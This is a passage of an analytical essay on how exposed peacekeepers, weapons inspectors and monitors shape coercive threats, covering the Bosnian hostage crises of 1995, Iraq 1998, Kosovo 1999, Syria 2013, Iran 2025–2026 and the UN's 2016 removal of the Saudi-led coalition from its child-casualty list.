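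Bosnian government forces, like Serb forces, detained peacekeepers. In January 1995 government soldiers in Srebrenica held about 100 of them for four days after a Dutch unit entered an area the soldiers had closed to it. The Dutch rarely patrolled there again. At a conference session in The Hague, the chairman, Tom Blanton, summed up the pattern of these months as "threat, escalation, hostage-taking, and de-escalation" (*Testing the "Safe Areas"*, transcript, 2015).

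### The Pale strikes, 25–26 May 1995

A four-month ceasefire expired on 1 May 1995, and fighting around Sarajevo soon intensified. After a Serb mortar round killed 11 people there on 7 May, Rose's successor, General Rupert Smith, asked for air strikes. Akashi refused, and General Bernard Janvier, the French Force Commander in Zagreb, also favoured caution. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, the three men had a long-running disagreement. Akashi and Janvier wanted UNPROFOR to stay neutral and avoid confrontation, while Smith wanted to break the cycle of escalation and retreat.

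On 24 May Janvier asked the Security Council to let him reduce the UN's exposure. He proposed replacing the battalions in the eastern safe areas with military observers and withdrawing his soldiers from the weapons collection points around Sarajevo. Either step would have lowered *H*. Several Council members objected because they suspected the UN's commanders opposed air power on principle and would not use it even after the soldiers had left. In that case, the safe areas would have lost their peacekeepers without gaining better protection from the air.

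Smith issued an ultimatum the same day. All heavy weapons around Sarajevo had to cease fire by noon on 25 May, and the Serbs had to return four that they had taken from the collection points. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to Security Council resolutions 982 (1995)* (1995), which Boutros-Ghali submitted on 30 May, records that UNPROFOR expected a significant risk to its exposed personnel if the Serbs did not comply. UNPROFOR left most of them in place, partly because the Serbs controlled movement around the collection points, and partly because confirming that the weapons had come back required people there, where the Serbs could seize them.

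The deadline passed, and on the afternoon of 25 May NATO bombed two bunkers in an ammunition dump near Pale, the Bosnian Serbs' wartime capital. Serb forces shelled every safe area except Žepa, and a single shell killed 71 people in the centre of Tuzla. NATO bombed the other six bunkers the next morning. Serb forces then seized military observers and surrounded more UN positions. Serb television showed captives handcuffed to possible targets.

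Counts of the hostages differ mainly because some include peacekeepers trapped at their posts and others do not. The United Nations' 1999 report counts more than 400 people who, by the afternoon of 26 May, were either hostages or unable to leave positions in Serb-held territory. The United Nations' report of 30 May 1995 separates the two groups, listing 199 detained and another 224 where the Serbs were blocking access and movement, or 423 in all. The often quoted figure of about 370 may include only some of those trapped. The best figure for the number in Serb custody on 30 May is 199, but 423 is better for judging *H* because Serb troops could probably have seized the trapped peacekeepers whenever they wanted.

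The UN had carried out its threat despite the risk that its personnel would be taken hostage, but it could not keep up the punishment, which is the difficulty Schelling saw in compellence. By the second evening, the Serbs held people whose survival depended on whether NATO bombed again, and NATO's own bombs might have killed some of them. When news of the hostage-taking reached New York on 26 May, officials there advised Akashi against further strikes unless a major violation left no choice. Akashi told Smith that, for the time being, the safety of UN personnel was to come before carrying out the mandate.

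One unit fought back. Early on 27 May, Serb soldiers wearing French uniforms captured a French post at the Vrbanja bridge in Sarajevo. The French commander in the city ordered a counter-attack, and his troops retook the bridge. Two French soldiers were killed. The commander did not need NATO's agreement or a decision from Zagreb to order the attack.

### Whether the UN traded air strikes for the hostages

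The Serbs released the hostages in groups between 2 and 18 June. Many people suspected that the UN had secured their release by promising to end air strikes. Janvier met Mladić on 4, 17 and 29 June without telling the press. At the first meeting, Mladić presented a written agreement linking the release of the hostages to an end to the use of air power. Janvier told officials in New York that he had refused to sign it, but only 11 days later, after they had asked him.

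When news of the meetings came out, reports claimed that Janvier had reached an understanding with Mladić. Russian President Boris Yeltsin said that French President Jacques Chirac had assured him that air strikes in Bosnia were over. On 21 June, NATO Secretary General Willy Claes asked the UN whether it had made any promises. Akashi replied that neither he nor Janvier had. Annan's researchers later examined the UN's archives and interviewed many of those involved. According to the UN's 1999 report, they found no facts suggesting that Janvier had made a deal.

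That finding deserves some weight, although Annan was hardly disinterested, since he had run the UN's peacekeeping department for much of the period, as he acknowledged. The dates support Janvier, because the first releases came two days before his first meeting with Mladić. Annan thought that Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, may have brought the releases about. But UN files would not necessarily show what national governments had promised. According to a conference report from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), records of telephone calls between the leaders of the key countries were still classified 20 years later. The documents make a signed agreement by Janvier unlikely, but they can't rule out a private assurance from the French or another government.

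The Serbs may not have needed a promise, since they could see that the strikes had stopped. On 19 June Akashi also wrote to Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb political leader, assuring him that the heavily armed troops then on their way to Bosnia would operate under the existing peacekeeping rules. The American ambassador to the UN publicly protested the letter. Schelling wanted assurances to reward compliance, but Akashi gave this one while the Serbs were still blocking aid and had not returned the weapons to UN control.

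### Air support at Srebrenica, July 1995

Srebrenica had about 600 Dutch peacekeepers, some 300 of them infantry. On 3 June, while hundreds of UN personnel were still hostage, Serb troops attacked and took a Dutch observation post. The Dutch commander had asked for close air support, but someone lower in the chain of command appears to have discouraged the request because of the hostages before it reached Zagreb.

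The main Serb attack on Srebrenica began on 6 July. Over the next three days, UNPROFOR's headquarters in Sarajevo turned down several Dutch requests for aircraft. At a meeting in Geneva on 8 July, Janvier told Boutros-Ghali that the Serbs were "holding all the cards" and that the 900 peacekeepers in the safe areas were potential hostages. The participants did not discuss the attack on Srebrenica because they had not yet learned how serious it was. By the evening of 9 July, the Serbs held 30 Dutch soldiers. Serb documents suggest that their commanders originally wanted only part of the safe area. They decided to take all of it after advancing more easily than they had expected, and local Serb officials later said that UNPROFOR had seemed unwilling or unable to stop them.

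Janvier and Akashi then told the Dutch to block the road into the town from the south and warned the Serbs that NATO would provide close air support if they attacked this blocking position. The warning may have done harm because it didn't cover attacks on the town's own defenders. The Serbs tried to go round the Dutch, and Annan thought they might have taken the warning to mean they could attack the Bosnian government's soldiers with impunity.

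On the evening of 10 July Serb infantry advanced, and the Dutch fired over their heads. The Dutch government left the decision on air support to Janvier, even if air support led to retaliation against the captured soldiers. He decided to wait, explaining that it was dark and that ground troops could stop infantry better than aircraft could. The next morning the Dutch sat in their bunkers expecting massive air strikes at about 7 a.m., while officials in Sarajevo and Zagreb waited to hear that the Serbs had resumed their attack. Akashi approved close air support at 12.17 p.m. By 2.07 p.m. a Serb flag was flying over a bakery in the town. At about 2.40 p.m. two aircraft dropped two bombs.

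The Serbs replied that if NATO's air attack continued, they would kill the Dutch hostages and shell the town and the compound where thousands of residents had gathered. The Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, asked Akashi to stop it because Serb soldiers were too close to Dutch troops, and Akashi had it called off. In the following days Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys.

Fear for the peacekeepers clearly influenced the refusal on 3 June and the decision to stop on 11 July. Its influence between those dates is harder to judge, because UN officials also misread Serb intentions, lost or misunderstood messages, and gave military reasons for waiting. The Dutch commander reported on 9 July that close air support was not feasible, because the Serbs would respond with artillery north of the town. By 11 July *H* also included the civilians around the Dutch base, who would have been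 in danger even if every Dutch soldier had been safe.

Fear for the peacekeepers' safety persisted after Srebrenica fell. On 14 July 1995, with Žepa also under attack, Janvier told his subordinates that close air support could not be considered in the present situation, according to the 1999 report.

### What changed before the bombing campaign

Three practical changes, and the political shock of Srebrenica, altered the UN's position over the next few weeks.

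| Change | Effect in the inequality |
| --- | --- |
| Peacekeepers left places the Serbs could easily seize | Lower *H* |
| A heavily armed reaction force arrived | Lower *q* and a stronger punishment (higher *V*) |
| Military commanders took over the UN's key | No single term changed, but a different person weighed them |
| Srebrenica fell and governments made new public commitments | Higher *R* |

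**Troops out of reach.** After the May hostage crisis Smith ordered his troops to concentrate in positions they could defend, and he spent June trying to get as many as possible out of Serb-held territory. The Serbs unintentionally finished much of this work for him. The 600 Dutch in Srebrenica and 120 Ukrainians in Žepa had made up most of Janvier's 900 potential hostages, and they left after the Serbs had captured both places. British troops withdrew from Goražde at the end of August. *H* was therefore lower partly because the UN had already failed to protect two of its safe areas. It wasn't zero, because many peacekeepers remained in Sarajevo within range of Serb guns, but the Serbs could no longer capture hundreds of people by surrounding isolated posts. (The monitors who left Kosovo before NATO bombed in 1999 removed a similar risk.)

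On 3 June 1995, European and NATO defence ministers agreed to form a reaction force of two heavily armed brigades, mostly French and British. Its artillery could protect peacekeepers, which should have lowered *q*, the chance that punishment would lead to harm. The force could also fire on Serb positions, which gave the UN a way to punish the Serbs without aircraft.

The equipment alone did not make a threat credible, because the UN's leaders disagreed about how to use it. Akashi and Janvier wanted the rapid reaction force to obey peacekeeping rules and avoid confrontation, and Akashi even objected to its name because it sounded too aggressive. Smith wanted the force to open routes to Sarajevo and the eastern safe areas, and said he would rather not have it if his superiors would not let him use it that way. The argument continued through June. In early July, UN troops escorting aid over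 Mount Igman, near Sarajevo, returned Serb fire with light and heavy weapons. By the end of August the force had guns on the mountain that could shell the Serbs around the city, and it used them in the attack of 30 August.

After an international meeting in London on 21 July, the UN transferred the power to give its consent to air strikes from Akashi to its military commanders. Janvier held this power first, but he was away when a shell hit the Markale market again on 28 August and killed more than 35 people, so Smith decided for the UN. Akashi had refused Smith's request for air strikes in May, but now Smith could agree to them himself. He kept the decision quiet until the last troops from Goražde had crossed Serb-held territory.

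This change took a vote from someone who put a high value on *H* and a low one on *V*, and gave it to a general who had argued for months that the UN would always be "stared down by the Serbs" unless it was prepared to fight. The change does not correspond to *V*, *R*, *C* or *H*. Participants in the 2015 conference agreed that the dual key had hampered the UN's response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Smith said at the conference that soldiers and politicians had failed to cooperate "until the very end", in August 1995.

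**Backing down became harder.** At the London meeting, governments threatened a substantial air campaign if the Serbs attacked Goražde, and NATO later extended the threat to the other safe areas. Srebrenica had just fallen, and governments would have found it very hard to do nothing again. Annan wrote that the international community "found a new will" after the town's fall. The mass murder there produced a resolve that the capture of more than 400 peacekeepers had not. The effect resembled a tripwire, except that the victims were the people the UN was supposed to protect.

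### Other explanations for the outcome

The Bosnian Serbs shot down two French airmen on the first day of the campaign and captured them, but NATO kept bombing. This is good evidence that a small number of hostages could no longer stop the campaign. It does not show why the Bosnian Serbs gave way, because by September they had several reasons to besides the bombing.

The Serbs were losing the war on the ground. Croatian forces drove Serb troops out of western Slavonia in May 1995. In late July, a separate Croat offensive captured the towns of Glamoč and Grahovo in south-western Bosnia. In early August, Croatia's army retook most of the remaining Serb-held land in Croatia within days, and in September, Croat and Bosnian government forces took a large part of western Bosnia while NATO was bombing. These defeats probably did more than the bombing to make the Serbs accept a peace plan that left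 them with about half of Bosnia, when they had once held far more. On 29 August, the day before NATO's campaign began, Bosnian Serb leaders signed a document giving Milošević the deciding vote in their negotiating team.

The ground war is a weaker explanation for the withdrawal of heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. The Serbs were losing territory mostly in the west, and they agreed to withdraw the weapons on 14 September, after NATO had bombed them for two weeks for refusing. They may also have wanted to free troops for the west, and the effects of the bombing and the ground war are hard to separate. Bombing also damaged the communications that the Serb army needed to move its reserves between fronts, so the air campaign and the ground offensives reinforced each other.

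Firmer American policy is the other main possible explanation. The United States had promised to send troops to help UNPROFOR leave if the mission collapsed, which gave President Clinton a strong reason to prevent that. His envoy Richard Holbrooke was also negotiating throughout the bombing, so the Serbs had someone to settle with. American pressure may help explain why NATO and the UN were willing to act, and it belongs in the model as a higher *V* or *R*.

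Washington had favoured heavier bombing before August 1995, but the dual key had let the UN refuse it. The United States had no large force in Bosnia, whereas Britain and France had thousands of soldiers there. A firmer American position would have had less effect in August if the Serbs could still have seized those soldiers and Akashi could still have refused air strikes.

The results of NATO's three ultimatums fit the hostage effect, but three cases are a small sample. In February 1994 few peacekeepers were on the Serb side of the line around Sarajevo, and NATO's threat largely worked without any bombing. In May 1995 several hundred were on the Serb side, and NATO backed down after two days of bombing. By September 1995 most had left, and NATO was able to keep bombing until the Serbs moved their guns. The Croat offensives cannot explain the difference between February 1994 and May 1995,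 because the Serbs had lost little ground in Bosnia by May 1995. But so much changed between May and September that nobody can say how the September campaign would have gone if the peacekeepers' departure had been the only change.

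## Inspectors and monitors in the path of military action: Iraq, Kosovo, Syria and Iran

Unlike the UN's commanders in Bosnia, weapons inspectors and ceasefire monitors cannot refuse an air strike that would endanger their own people. They visit sites, ask for documents and report violations, and states then use those reports to decide whether to threaten force. A government with nobody in the target's territory can therefore threaten force while unarmed inspectors or monitors are there.

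The inspectors' presence can still affect the threat, because an attack could kill them by accident, which adds to *C*, and the target could detain them in reply. Both risks fall once the inspectors leave, and the target can see them leave. A withdrawal can therefore signal a possible attack, even if the person who ordered it only wanted to keep staff safe. How much the target learns from it depends on how much the inspectorate knows about the attacker's plans.

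### Iraq, November and December 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the job of finding and destroying Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did the same for Iraq's nuclear programme. On 31 October 1998 Iraq stopped all cooperation with UNSCOM. The Security Council condemned the decision, and the American deputy representative told the Council that the United States had "the authority to act".

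On the evening of 10 November Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, decided to take all his staff out of Iraq. In a letter to the Council, cited by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, he said he had withdrawn them, and done so quickly, mainly for their safety. He had consulted the Council's president and the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, and had been in touch with Kofi Annan's office. Annan was angry to learn of the withdrawal from ElBaradei, who telephoned him at 3.30 in the morning, so the UN can hardly have planned it as a signal.

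Butler nevertheless told reporters on 11 November that his staff were in Bahrain and could be in Baghdad within 24 hours if Iraq changed its mind, according to a summary in the United Nations' *UNSCOM Briefing* (1998). Iraq promised on 14 November to cooperate again, and the inspectors returned on the 17th.

Of all the withdrawals in these four countries, this one looks most like a successful signal, though the only evidence for that is the timing. Iraq gave way within four days, without any bombing. But according to a chronology posted to the mailing list of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq (CASI), the United States was making military threats at the time. Iraq might have conceded to those threats even if the inspectors had stayed in Baghdad.

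The second withdrawal went differently. Butler and ElBaradei both reported on the month since the inspectors' return, and Annan passed their reports to the Security Council on 15 December. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, ElBaradei's short report found that Iraq had cooperated enough for the IAEA to do its work efficiently, but Butler concluded that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. He had asked for 12 sets of documents and received one, which seemed not to contain what he was looking for.

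The United States had decided how to respond to a negative report from UNSCOM before it received one. According to the Arms Control Association, the US and British governments ordered their forces on 13 December to attack from the 16th. A chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies quotes General Henry Shelton, the most senior American officer, as saying that the United States had already resolved in November to attack at once if the report was negative. On either account, the inspectors were still working in Iraq after the decision, so their presence had not prevented it.

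Their presence may have affected the timetable, but only by a day or two. The CASI chronology dates the departure of UNSCOM's staff to 14–15 December. An AFP dispatch from Baghdad, also circulated by CASI, describes weapons experts and UN aid workers leaving early on the 16th, and is probably the better guide to when the evacuation ended. The bombing began later that day, while the Security Council was discussing Butler's report. Iraq therefore had at most two days to realise that an attack was coming and make a new offer. It had also seen the inspectors leave in November without an attack following. The December departure seems to have been a precaution before an attack Washington had already decided on, and it came too late to help the threat work.

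Making the attack depend on Butler's report may have raised *R*, because the United States would have looked foolish if it had ignored a negative finding. But it also damaged the inspectors by giving Iraq and its supporters reason to suspect that the finding was meant to justify the attack. According to the Acronym Institute, Butler had to insist the next day that he had not written the report to suit American purposes. The bombing lasted four days. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and UN disarmament inspections resumed only in November 2002, under a new body.

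### Kosovo, October 1998 to March 1999

The monitors in Kosovo were there because an earlier threat had worked. On 13 October 1998 NATO authorised air strikes against Yugoslavia over its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. The same day Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, reached an agreement with Richard Holbrooke. Loquai, a former German general, writes that people who took part in the Belgrade talks thought the prospect of air strikes had made Milošević concede. The agreement let in up to 2,000 unarmed "verifiers" from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members included Yugoslavia's neighbours and the NATO countries. As at Sarajevo in February 1994, a successful threat left unarmed or lightly armed people where the target could seize them the next time it was threatened.

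NATO tried to limit this exposure by stationing an extraction force across the border in Macedonia. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *NATO Verification Mission and Extraction Force (EF)* describes its task as bringing the verifiers to safety if necessary, along with diplomats and prominent Kosovars. In the model, a rescue force lowers *q* because a target that expects to lose its captives has less reason to take them. The force would probably have helped most if the danger had grown slowly. If Yugoslav forces had detained hundreds of verifiers in one afternoon, the rescuers would have had to cross the border and search for them in a province full of hostile troops.

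The danger grew slowly. On 19 March 1999 the OSCE's chairman, the Norwegian foreign minister Knut Vollebaek, ordered the mission to withdraw immediately. In its announcement, the OSCE (1999) cited the failure of peace talks in Paris and worsening conditions for the verifiers. In a later report to the Security Council, published by the United Nations (1999), the OSCE added that incidents affecting the safety of the mission's staff had increased over the previous three weeks. The mission was losing its ability to do its job while the Yugoslav authorities gradually got what they wanted by force. Serbian forces had apparently begun an offensive in the Čičavica hills while the Paris talks were still going on.

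The verifiers drove out on 20 March, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. Their reports and announcements give the failed talks and the danger to staff as reasons for leaving. They probably also left to clear the way for NATO, though this is an inference. Vollebaek had first consulted the foreign ministers of the Contact Group, which included the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Butler's withdrawal in November 1998 had surprised even the UN Secretary-General, whereas the governments that would decide on the bombing were consulted about this one. It should therefore have been a clearer warning to Milošević than Butler's was to Iraq. He still did not concede in the four days before the bombing, which lasted until June. Either he still doubted the threat, or he believed it and preferred the bombing to NATO's terms.

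NATO authorised strikes in October but carried them out only five months later, after the verifiers had left. The verifiers had arrived as part of a settlement that removed the immediate reason for strikes, so for much of that time NATO had less cause to attack. Nobody can tell how much concern for the verifiers' safety also contributed to the delay.

The withdrawal covered only the mission's international staff. William Walker, the American who led them, told the local employees the news and said it was "a very painful moment" (OSCE (1999)). An organisation can order its foreign staff out of a country in a day, but the drivers and interpreters it hired locally have families and homes there, and the target's police may know where they live.

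From Macedonia, the mission could no longer observe Kosovo directly, so by early April it was trying to piece together a picture of abuses there (OSCE, 1999) as ethnic Albanians fled in huge numbers. OSCE's *Kosovo Verification Mission supports UNHCR relief efforts* (1999) reports 250 remaining staff in the Macedonian town of Ohrid and describes an agreement for them to help refugees. The OSCE had called the withdrawal temporary, and a new OSCE mission replaced the old one on 1 July. The OSCE could return because NATO had won and Yugoslav forces had left the province, so it no longer needed Milošević's permission.

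### Damascus, August 2013

Thirteen UN inspectors, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, arrived in Damascus on 18 August 2013 to investigate reports of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. Three days later a gas attack hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of the city. President Obama began to consider a limited strike on the Syrian government while the inspectors were in a Damascus hotel.

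The inspectors were in danger before anyone had attacked Syria. Snipers fired on their convoy as it headed for Ghouta, according to Vatican Radio's *Ban appeals to ‘all sides’ to support UN chemical weapons team* (2013). Holding back a strike would not have protected them from snipers, so *q* in the model excludes that danger. A strike would have added danger from American missiles and from what the Syrian government or its allies might do afterward.

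Firstpost's *UN chemical weapon experts visit Damascus suburbs* (2013) reports that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon publicly asked that no one act until the inspectors had finished. On 29 August, after speaking to Obama, he announced that the team would leave by the morning of 31 August, and the inspectors crossed into Lebanon on schedule. The American public radio station WFAE (2013) reported that their departure removed "a political and practical roadblock" to a US strike.

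Ban's request and the timetable are both on record, but the claim that Obama waited because of either is an inference by journalists. A UN spokesman called the suggestion that the inspectors' departure opened the way to an attack "grotesque" and an affront to UN staff. He also had a practical reason to resent it, because a government that expects an attack soon after inspectors leave has a reason to stop them from leaving.

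Striking while the UN team was in Syria could have killed UN staff and would have pre-empted their findings. The team's departure removed the danger to staff, but the inspectors still needed perhaps two more weeks to report. A target could use the wait for findings to delay a strike without detaining anyone, by continually offering the inspectors more to look at. On its last working day, the team visited a government military hospital to assess information that Syria had supplied, according to the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 30 August 2013* (2013). The Syrian government may well have wanted that information investigated for its own sake, but a government in its position would have had an interest in a longer visit either way.

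Later events suggest that the inspectors were not the main obstacle to a strike. On the day they left, Obama announced that he would ask Congress to approve one. Britain's parliament had already refused its support. No strike followed, and in September Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons under a plan the United States and Russia had negotiated. The threat seems to have had some effect, since Syria gave up weapons it had not previously admitted having. But Syria conceded about two weeks after the inspectors left, while Washington was still publicly arguing about whether to attack, so their departure can't have made much difference.

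The UN had not withdrawn everyone, either. Lee (2013), a reporter who covers the UN, wrote that about 1,000 other UN staff, including Syrians, were still in Syria. He also asked a UN spokesman whether the inspectors could expect to return after a missile strike, and got no answer. They did return, since there was no strike, and RFE/RL's *UN chemical inspectors leave Syria* (2013) reports that a further visit ended on 30 September.

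### Iran, June 2025 to November 2026

In Iran, the inspectors did not leave until after the attack. The IAEA has a "safeguards agreement" with each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it checks that the country does not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 12 June 2025 its 35-nation Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its agreement. The same day Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. They never went, because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and the attacks stopped two days later.

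IAEA inspectors were in Iran the whole time. IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025), issued as the fighting ended, says they were ready to return to the sites. Their presence did not stop either attacker, and nothing in the sequence of events suggests it delayed them. The risk to the inspectors was probably small. Diplomats quoted in The New Arab's *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on* said only a handful remained once the war began. Inspectors in a Tehran hotel were some way from the enrichment plants, and Iran had little to gain by harming UN staff while asking the world to condemn the attacks.

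A bombing raid on defended sites works best as a surprise, so an attacker may even prefer the inspectors to stay, since an evacuation would warn the target. A threatener, by contrast, needs the target to see the threat and have time to comply. There is no public evidence that Israel or the United States used the inspectors' presence to preserve surprise. But the episode weakens the signal, because Iran now knows it can be attacked while inspectors are in Tehran.

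Sources disagree about why the IAEA's inspectors left Iran. The National's *UN nuclear inspectors leave Iran* (2025) reports that the last team left on 4 July, after Iran decided to suspend cooperation, which suggests that Iran forced them out. But according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons, before Iran's president signed the suspension law on 2 July. The IAEA's account is probably more reliable on the timing, since the decision was its own. It attributes the danger to the military attacks, though these had stopped by 24 June. Some diplomats were also worried about hostility inside Iran, where officials and newspapers accused the agency of having paved the way for the bombing with its critical report of 31 May.

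Inspectors returned to Iran sooner than they had to Iraq, but not to the most important sites. They visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in late August 2025. In September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo with the Iranian foreign minister on how inspections would resume at all sites. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution pressing Iran for information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. By late February 2026, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had visited none of the facilities hit in the attacks and 12 of the 13 declared facilities that were spared. The exception was a power station in the early stages of construction.

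Iran gave its reasons in a letter of 2 February. It wrote that continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable and practically impossible, and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi replied that Iran could not make its obligations conditional in this way. On 26 February he attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the next week. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its verification work a second time.

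Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only Bushehr. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records an inspection there on 1–3 June. Later that month, after the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)), but none took place at the bombed sites. On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to those sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the IAEA wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

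Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). They pointed out that inspectors had long been ready to return. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

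Iran also argues that what inspectors learn could help an attacker choose targets, a complaint the Iranian outlet ABNA sets out at length in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. The argument suits a government that may have something to hide, but it is not absurd, because an accurate account of which machines survived the bombing would help anyone planning to bomb them again. Any inspectorate whose members include possible attackers would face the same objection, as would inspectors under a future AI agreement.

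### The price of taking inspectors out

| Episode | Inspectors left | Attack began | Inspection afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, November 1998 | 10–11 November | No attack | Resumed on 17 November |
| Iraq, December 1998 | By 16 December | 16 December | Resumed in November 2002 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 20 March | 24 March | New OSCE mission on 1 July, after Yugoslav forces had left |
| Syria, 2013 | 31 August | No attack | Resumed in September |
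| Iran, 2025 | 4 July | 13 June | Undamaged sites from late August; bombed sites still closed in November 2026 |

Inspectors who left before a threatened attack that never came were back within weeks. After the attacks on Iraq and Iran, the target kept them out of the places they most wanted to see, for years in Iraq and for well over a year so far in Iran. This pattern suggests that inspectors lose little access by withdrawing if the threat works, but much more if someone has to carry it out. However, five episodes prove little, and both quick returns followed concessions by the target, which would have made it easier to readmit inspectors anyway.

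The reason is that bringing inspectors home does not protect the agency's access. Suppose the agency in the earlier example values its access to the weapons plant at 12 and is sure to lose it if it freezes the accounts. Even with all sixty inspectors home, the right-hand side of the inequality is still 16 (4 + 12), against 13 on the left. The government can therefore defeat the threat without holding any inspectors. Its counter-threat is also easy to believe, because refusing visas does it little harm.

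The state that attacks may not value access as highly as the inspectorate does. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the first attack began, enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency aims to check such material every month, but by late November 2026 it had been unable to do so for more than 17 months and did not know where the material was. Only Israel and the United States decided on the attacks, but the loss affects every government that relied on the inspections. In Bosnia, the UN's veto had made NATO take account of the UN's exposed people. Nothing made Israel or the United States take account of the IAEA's access, which had also already shrunk by February 2026.

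The lack of inspectors also makes it harder to offer the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs, because a state that demands an end to enrichment must be able to tell when it has ended. Iran wants the threats lifted before it lets inspectors in, but the Western governments will not believe that Iran has nothing to hide until inspectors are there.

Satellite images fill part of the gap. In February 2026 IAEA analysts saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but they could not tell what the vehicles were doing. Grossi told the Security Council that October that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. Satellite images can support that kind of claim about buildings, but they can't show whether the uranium is still in the tunnels.

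## International bodies that rely on a state they accuse: the UN in 2016 and the International Criminal Court since 2025

Iran could shut out the IAEA's inspectors because it controlled the sites they wanted to see. A state can also put pressure on an overseer from a distance by cutting off money or services the overseer needs. In June 2016 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took a Saudi-led military coalition off a list of forces that kill and injure children, and then said publicly that he had feared for the funding of UN programmes. The United States has imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) since February 2025, and it extended them to the court itself in October 2026. The court relies on American software and needs banks that will handle its money. It has lost suppliers and time, but the arrest warrants that had angered the US government were still in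 force at the end of November 2026.

Ban could decide for himself who was on the list, whereas the ICC's judges issue warrants under a treaty that sets out when they must do so. That difference may explain the two outcomes, but so may other differences between the cases.

### Four days on the list

A Saudi-led coalition joined Yemen's civil war in March 2015, with British and American backing. The UN Secretary-General reports to the Security Council every year on children in armed conflict and lists the armies and armed groups responsible for grave violations. The list carries no automatic penalty, so the punishment is mainly disgrace. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's report of 2 June 2016 listed the coalition.

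UN staff had verified that the war killed or injured 1,953 children in Yemen in 2015, about six times the figure for 2014. According to Amnesty International's *UN*, a statement issued that month, the report held the coalition responsible for 510 of the deaths and 667 of the injuries. That makes 1,177 children, or 60 per cent of all the casualties. (DW's *Ban chides Saudi Arabia over blacklist pressure* applies the 60 per cent to the 785 deaths alone, but 510 is 65 per cent of 785.)

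The Saudi ambassador to the UN, Abdallah al-Mouallimi, complained that the listing rested on "inaccurate and incomplete" information. On 6 June Ban accepted a Saudi proposal for the UN and the coalition to review the cases together, and took the coalition off the list until the review ended. His spokesman's statement, reproduced in Human Wrongs Watch's *UN Forced to Remove Saudi-Led Coalition’s Attacks on Yemen from Report* (2016), gave accuracy as the reason. Al-Mouallimi called the removal "unconditional and irreversible", according to The Himalayan Times' *UN takes Saudi coalition off Yemen list of child violators*.

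Three days later Ban gave a different reason. He called the removal one of the most "painful and difficult decisions" he had ever had to make, and said it was unacceptable for member states to exert undue pressure (United Nations' *Content of report on conflict-affected children 'will not change,' asserts Ban* (2016)). He said he had considered "the very real prospect that millions of other children would suffer grievously" if countries cut off money for UN programmes, as someone had suggested to him (quoted in Public Finance Focus' *Yemen*). He mentioned children in Palestine, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen.

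Saudi Arabia denied making any threat. Ban did not say in those remarks who had made the suggestion, but a summary by ASIL, the American Society of International Law, attributes the threats to Saudi and allied officials. The day before Ban spoke, Human Rights Watch (2016) noted that the media had reported a threat to withdraw hundreds of millions of dollars. Ban had a motive to blame others for an unpopular decision, and the Saudis had a motive to deny threatening aid to children. Ban's account is still more plausible, because doubts about the report's accuracy do not explain why he removed the coalition before anyone had reviewed a single case and then insisted that the text would not change.

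In the model, the aid programmes were the exposed asset, and Ban judged *q*, the chance of losing them, high enough to outweigh the value of the listing. The counter-threat was easy to believe because donors can stop their payments and resume them later. Ban kept *R*, the damage from backing down, fairly low by making the removal temporary, pending a review, which was less humiliating than admitting that the UN had given in. He then lost much of that advantage by explaining his decision, because every other government on the list could see that a threat to funding could work. The explanation did, however, bring the Saudis some of the bad publicity they had wanted to avoid.

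Amnesty International said the UN had never before removed a state it had listed. It added that Ban had left Israel off the 2015 list despite credible allegations about the previous year's war in Gaza. An omission like that attracts less attention than a removal, and outsiders can rarely tell whether pressure caused it.

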